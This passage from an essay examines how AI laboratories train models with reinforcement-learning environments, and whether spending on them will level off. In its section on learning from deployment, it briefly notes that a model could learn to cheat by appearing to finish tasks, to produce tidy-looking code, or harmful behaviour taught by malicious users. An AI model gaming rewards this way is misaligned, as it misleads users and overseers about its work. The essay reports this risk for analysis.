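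| Category | Student | Teacher | log(teacher / student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground transport | 30% | 95% | +1.15 |
| Local travel | 60% | 3% | −3.00 |

If the student writes "Local travel", the large negative number makes that choice less likely next time. This training gives feedback on every token, which answers part of Ord's objection, and it needs no grader. Unlike supervised training on the transcript, it also doesn't require the student to memorise the week's conversation.

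The method depends on the teacher having learned the right lesson. If the accounts department had been filing taxi expenses wrongly, the student would learn the mistake. The method is also weaker when the student makes an error early in a long task. Everything the student writes afterwards follows from that error, so the teacher is commenting on a situation it would never have reached. Patel mentions that the teacher could possibly fix this by rewriting the attempt from the error onwards.

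He also describes a more speculative idea he calls dreaming. The model would build a simulation of one user's work and practise in it, so that it learns much more from a little real experience. The game-playing system EfficientZero did something similar with Atari games. After two hours of real play it would probably beat a human novice, because it had also played many simulated games in its own model of the rules. An office has no fixed rules to learn, though, and a model that simulated its colleagues wrongly would practise for situations that differ from the real ones.

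By late 2026, Cursor had shown that deployment can improve one narrow skill across many users. Researchers had used on-policy self-distillation for other purposes, such as making rubric judges more consistent. Patel suggests that models might use it to learn on the job at the end of 2027, when a user might work with a model for a week and then give it a thumbs up or down.

A thumbs up is weak evidence of good work. A programmer may accept an edit that contains a hidden bug, or reject a sound one because a colleague interrupted her. As with graders, errors that many users share matter more than random ones. If users tend to accept code that looks tidy, the model would learn to produce tidy-looking code. Malicious users could also try to teach it something harmful.

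Privacy is a harder problem for this method than for Cursor's, because the facts worth learning are often confidential. If a laboratory distilled one law firm's sessions into weights that every customer shares, the firm's strategy might appear in a rival's conversation with the model. Training a separate copy for each customer would avoid this, but each copy would have less experience to learn from.

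Laboratories also test a particular set of weights before release, and every later update makes those tests a little less informative. A deployed model could learn to cheat from users who reward it for appearing to finish a task, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that wider misconduct could follow. The laboratory could instead collect experience for a month, train a new version and test it before release, which would keep the tests informative but delay the model's learning. A model that never stops learning would always be in development, a stage at which OpenAI's safety rules already require safeguards for models with dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Help Net Security.

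## Whether the pipeline will level off

Laboratories can't yet learn much from most of their customers' work, so they keep paying for simulated environments. Leveling off could mean that a model stops learning from a given set of environments, that each further dollar spent on environments buys a smaller improvement, or that laboratories replace human building with another method while their models keep improving.

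Suppose a laboratory owns 10,000 bookkeeping tasks and its model now passes nearly all of them. Training on them no longer improves the model, but 10,000 tasks in another field might still help a lot. If the new tasks help only half as much as the bookkeeping tasks did for the same money, returns are falling even though the model is still improving. If software then starts making the tasks, people lose the work of building them, perhaps just as progress speeds up.

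### When a fixed set stops teaching

The most thorough measurements of how a fixed set runs out come from mathematics. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) on RL experiments. They describe a model's progress with an S-shaped curve:

score = starting score + (ceiling − starting score) / (1 + (M / C)ᴮ)

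C is the computing power spent, M is the amount at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In one comparison, B was about 2 for their best training method, which would give these results:

| Computing power spent | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| M | 50% |
| 2 × M | 80% |
| 4 × M | 94% |
| 8 × M | 98% |

In the study's largest test, an 8-billion-parameter model practised repeatedly on about 52,000 mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half.

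The formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, but the researchers could raise the ceiling without adding any problems. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61% in one experiment. It also rose when they let the model write longer answers, used more problems per update, or permanently dropped problems that the model passed at least 90% of the time. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and beat the smaller one's result with a sixth of the RL computing power. A plateau therefore doesn't prove that a set of tasks is no longer useful for training, because a larger model, or one trained by a better method, might still learn from them. Khatri and colleagues left the effect of more training data to future work, so their curves give little evidence of how much new environments would help.

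An S-shaped curve also always has a ceiling, whether or not the model is near one. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a straight line, in which every doubling of computing power adds the same number of points. The team trained one model on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Over the first 200 steps, the curve and the line often fitted almost equally well. The team then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the computing power used, and the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line while the mixed run flattened out. Early results may therefore not show whether a plateau is coming. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

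The same experiments suggest one way a model can exhaust its tasks. Cheng and colleagues counted the different strategies in 16 answers to each of 240 questions, before and after training on mathematics. The average per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On several mathematics tests, the trained model succeeded more often on a single attempt, but it solved fewer problems than before when given 1,024 attempts at each. This matters for later training because a model can learn from a very hard task only if at least one attempt succeeds.

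This narrowing isn't inevitable. On BoxNet, a reasoning task that the original model rarely solved, training raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Across the 240 questions, about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. The original model might have used some of these strategies if it had answered each question more times.

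A laboratory can also get more from a fixed set of tasks by repeating them. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, kept the total amount of training the same but varied the number of distinct mathematics problems. Using each problem 25 times barely reduced accuracy, while using each 100 times caused overfitting, in which a model gets better at its training problems but worse at others. Twenty-five uses is far more than the couple per run that Erdil mentions.

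However, Tan and colleagues measured this on similar mathematics problems, while Erdil was concerned that repetition would keep a model from learning to generalise. In the team's wider tests, the training barely helped with code or science and made larger models worse at a logic puzzle.

### What further spending buys

Whether new environments keep helping depends on how they differ from existing ones. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four things a laboratory can add: worlds, variants, tasks and repeated attempts at the same task. A world is a repository, website or application with its own contents. A variant changes the tools or rules within a world.

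They trained models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and measured loss, defined as the negative logarithm of the success rate, so a lower loss means more successes. Each ingredient can remove part of the loss, and that part shrinks as a power of the quantity:

removable loss ∝ quantity^(−α)

The last two columns of this table follow from their estimates of α:

| Ingredient | α | Reduction in removable loss from doubling it | Increase needed to halve the removable loss |
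|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 0.44 | 26% | 5 times |
| Variants of a world | 0.28 | 18% | 12 times |
| Tasks | about 0.26 | 16% | 14 times |
| Attempts at the same task | 0.11 | 7% | about 550 times |

Returns diminish for all four ingredients, but at very different rates. In one comparison, two training runs with the same computing power ended 14 percentage points apart because they divided it differently among the ingredients. A laboratory whose results are flattening may just be putting too much of its computing power into one of them.

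When the researchers replaced 64 coding environments that were variants of one repository with 8 variants of each of 8 repositories, success on unfamiliar repositories rose from 18.0% to 26.1%. Adding tasks to a small pool of environments brought almost no improvement. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for this. Practice on more tasks in one environment improves a model's expected score there, which isn't the same as its average score across many environments. Writing 500 tasks for one copy of Slack lowers the cost per task, but those tasks may teach less than the same number spread over several applications.

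Other experiments show the same falling returns as the number of environments grows. In *Agent-World* (2026), a model's average score on four kinds of tool use rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978. The gains were large up to 500 environments and smaller after that.

*EnvFactory* (2026) reports a bigger gain from increasing the number of environments from 50 to 75 than from 75 to 85. This is weak evidence that gains are levelling off, because the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10. Models trained on OpenSWE's coding tasks were still improving when training stopped, though each further gain needed twice as much training as the one before.

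Price matters as much as these rates. He and colleagues calculate that buying new worlds is the best use of money until a world costs more than about $40. The generated tasks in their calculation cost $0.18 each, so this limit is about 220 times the price of a task. Human-built copies of websites and applications cost hundreds or thousands of times the $40 limit.

If only relative prices matter, a $20,000 website copy would be worth buying alongside $1,000 tasks, since it costs as much as 20 of them. A $300,000 copy of Slack, which costs as much as 300 tasks, would be slightly too expensive. This is a rough guide, because the experiments used small models and mostly cheap, generated material.

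### Mechanize's case for a much larger set

Mechanize's founders think current training sets are far too small to show what RL can do. Barnett and colleagues roughly estimate that repeating DeepSeek-R1's RL run with a thousand times more computing power and the same amount of task reuse would require 10,000 years' worth of tasks.

Ten thousand years is about 88 million hours, since the estimate counts every hour of the day. If each task represented eight hours of work, the laboratory would need 11 million tasks. Having people build them at $1,000 each would cost $11 billion, about ten times the spending that Anthropic reportedly discussed in 2025. With longer tasks, the laboratory would need fewer, but each would cost more. Reusing tasks more would reduce both the number needed and the total cost.

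Barnett and colleagues propose replication training, in which the model gets a detailed specification of an existing program and must write one that behaves identically. The original program is the reference for grading, as in Mechanize's emulator task. Because much software already exists, this gives RL training material closer to the ready-made text that GPT-3 learned from. They expect it to teach models to follow long instructions exactly, notice earlier mistakes and keep working carefully on projects that would take a person a month.

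Barnett and colleagues also admit that good tests would still take substantial engineering and that programmers rarely need exact copies. Copying a program teaches little about finding out what a customer wants. The falling returns in the other experiments are another reason for doubt, although none of those experiments came near this scale, and a broad skill could in principle appear only with much larger sets. Barnett and colleagues sell environments themselves, but they don't expect replication training to automate all work, and they call it a bridge to another method.

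### Better environments and the overall trend

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts the more optimistic claim that progress will jump above its existing trend once laboratories get good environments. He thinks better environments already drove much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. In his view, a steady trend is the sum of many advances that each look like a breakthrough to the people working on them, and progress would have slowed without those advances. He therefore expects better environments to help keep progress on its existing trend.

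His argument also applies if laboratories neglected environments until recently. A company that moves staff and money into environments takes them from other work that was probably almost as useful, so the net gain is smaller than it looks. He similarly argues that even fixing training mistakes that waste three-quarters of a laboratory's computing power would be worth only about half a year of normal progress.

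One difficulty is deciding which trend counts as normal. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than three dozen benchmarks, using at least four for each model (Epoch AI). Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the highest score has risen roughly linearly, by 14 points a year, while models without such reasoning have improved by 6 points a year (Epoch AI).

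Greenblatt agrees that RL and reasoning probably sped up progress somewhat in 2025. A new training method can therefore change the rate of progress, even if later improvements to that method become part of the trend. He also accepts that advances could run out, or that the trend could be the early part of an S-shaped curve.

The index has not levelled off, but it doesn't measure how much human-built environments contributed. Over the same period, laboratories bought more chips, improved their training methods, generated more tasks automatically and let models reason for longer. If human-built environments provided 6 of the 14 points one year and 1 the next, while generated ones made up the difference, the line would look the same. The gap between 14 and 6 points doesn't isolate the contribution of human-built environments either, because reasoning models also practised on mathematics and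 coding problems that needed no simulated office.

Suppliers often can't provide the missing information. One founder told Barber and Denain it would be "pretty hard to answer" whether customers used the company's environments for RL or to produce example solutions. A laboratory could find out by training the same model twice, once with the human-built tasks and once without. At full scale, it would have to pay for a second large training run, and it would have little reason to share the result with competitors.

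### Building in skills or learning on the job

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel treats the spending on environments as evidence about how close human-level AI is. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, laboratories are wasting money by teaching them to use Excel in advance, and if they won't, human-level AI is not near.

Patel illustrates the effort of building skills into models with a biologist who examines slides to decide whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel replies that another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that most jobs involve many such small judgements. People learn them without anyone designing a training programme for each one.

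He also doubts that RL only has to produce an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how AI can learn on the job. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could work this out. He adds that a laboratory with only this aim wouldn't need to teach its model to make consultants' slides.

The main reply is that varied practice might teach a model how to learn. A model that has used 300 different accounting applications may have learned to read the help pages, try one entry and check what changed. Practising with Excel would then be useful even if the finished model could have learned Excel by itself, because it got the ability to do so from this kind of practice. Patel presents this as the laboratories' bet in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, and calls its success "an open empirical question". He also gives RL a larger role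 than in his earlier essay, as the training that makes a model competent enough to start gaining real experience.

There is little evidence on this reply. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced EBR-bench, which tests whether models get better at a complex board game by playing it. The first results suggested that models struggle to learn from experience. That counts against the idea that existing training has produced a strong general ability to learn, but results from one game can't show what more varied training would do.

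The gains in *Agent-World* don't settle the question either, because a model can score higher in new environments just by starting with better habits. A more direct test would train one model in 50 environments and another in 5,000, then measure how much each improves between its first and tenth attempts at an unfamiliar task.

Patel's argument also leaves out timing. A laboratory that sells a model this year can profit from training it to use Excel, even if a later model won't require that training. Patel thinks human-level learning on the job could take another 5 to 10 years. The spending shows that laboratories expect built-in skills to be useful for a while, which is compatible with human-level AI arriving either soon after that or much later. Patel accepts that it makes sense to train every copy of a model to use common tools such as browsers. His objection is strongest for knowledge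 that only one company needs, because a laboratory can't spread the cost of teaching it over many customers.

Patel is an investor in Mechanize. His claim that building in skills may be pointless goes against his financial interest, while his later claim that models need replayable practice favors it. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil have a more direct interest in predicting large purchases of environments. Greenblatt does not sell environments.

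### How long human builders will be needed

Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, argues in *The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine* (2025) that models will need human teachers as long as people can do tasks that models can't. He describes a project in which 100 people looked for mistakes by a frontier model and wrote rubrics for them. At first everyone could find failures, but six months later only 20 could. Mercor then gave the model more tools and set tasks that would take a person more than ten hours, and all 100 could contribute again.

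The example supports Foody's claim that a model can master one kind of task while people still find harder ones. It also shows why the work gets more expensive. If Mercor paid all 100 people equally and each successful person found the same number of failures, the cost per failure rose fivefold when only 20 could contribute. Longer tasks let the other 80 contribute again, but each task took more expert time to write and check. Foody's company sells that time, and he gives no figures for the cost.

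His rule also does little to establish who has to build the environments. People may be better than a model at a job even if software assembles most of the practice material from existing records, as several automated systems already do. Greenblatt expects this handover to be gradual. Demand for human builders could therefore fall well before models can do every human task.

Laboratories may be limited in how much of a training set they can generate. A study by He and colleagues mixed real and synthetic material in different proportions. Performance fell 5% below the result with real material alone when the ratio of synthetic to real reached about 9 to 1 for environments, about 3 to 1 for tasks, and about 1.4 to 1 for recorded attempts.

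Synthetic environments may stay useful for training the longest because they run as code, so a program catches many errors at every step. If similar limits apply to frontier models, people or real workplaces would still have to supply some of the training material. But the limits depend on the quality of the generator, and better methods could raise them.

Erdil and colleagues also argue that, with a fixed budget, a laboratory that generates more tasks gets less varied ones with less informative scores. This makes human work most valuable where generated tasks are weakest, but it doesn't determine what share of the budget should go to people.

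### An illustrative budget

A simple budget shows how rising complexity could squeeze human building even while spending grows. One supplier estimates that the complexity of its environments has to double every six to eight months. If the cost of a task rises in proportion, it grows each year by a factor of 2^(12/8), or 2.8, to 2^(12/6), or 4. To keep making the same number of tasks, builders must become more productive at this rate:

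yearly productivity growth = growth in cost per task / growth in budget

If the budget doubles every year, builders have to become 1.4 to 2 times as productive each year. The table starts with a $10 million budget and tasks that cost $1,000 each.

| Year | Budget | Tasks without productivity gains, if complexity doubles every 8 months | The same, if it doubles every 6 months | Productivity needed to keep making 10,000 tasks |
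|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10 million | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1 | $20 million | 7,100 | 5,000 | 1.4 to 2 times |
| 2 | $40 million | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2 to 4 times |
| 3 | $80 million | 3,500 | 1,250 | 2.8 to 8 times |

Coding agents can provide some of this productivity, but only in the parts of the job that they speed up. Suppose quality assurance, which takes most of an engineer's time at Mechanize, fills 70% of a builder's week, and agents cut the time spent on everything else to zero. The builder becomes 1 / 0.7, or about 1.43, times as productive. That would offset about one year of rising complexity at the slower rate and six months at the faster one. After that, agents would have to speed up quality assurance too.

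The result depends heavily on the assumption that cost rises in proportion to complexity. If making a task four times as complex only doubles its cost, the cost per task grows 1.7 to 2 times a year. A budget that doubles every year would then pay for at least as many tasks as before, even if productivity doesn't improve.

Spending on environments can't double indefinitely, though. Greenblatt thought it reasonable for AI companies to spend 5% of their total budgets on environments. If that spending doubled every year for three years while total budgets stayed the same, its share would rise to 40%. Total budgets would have to grow eightfold over those years to keep the share at 5%.

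Making fewer tasks doesn't necessarily slow progress. A model may learn more from one task that takes a person a week than from ten that each take an hour, and a laboratory can reuse the longer task or add generated tasks around it. If people built only the new worlds and software wrote most of the tasks inside them, the laboratory's budget for human work would go toward adding worlds, which helped most in He and colleagues' experiments. People would then make a smaller share of the tasks, even if the laboratory paid them more in total.
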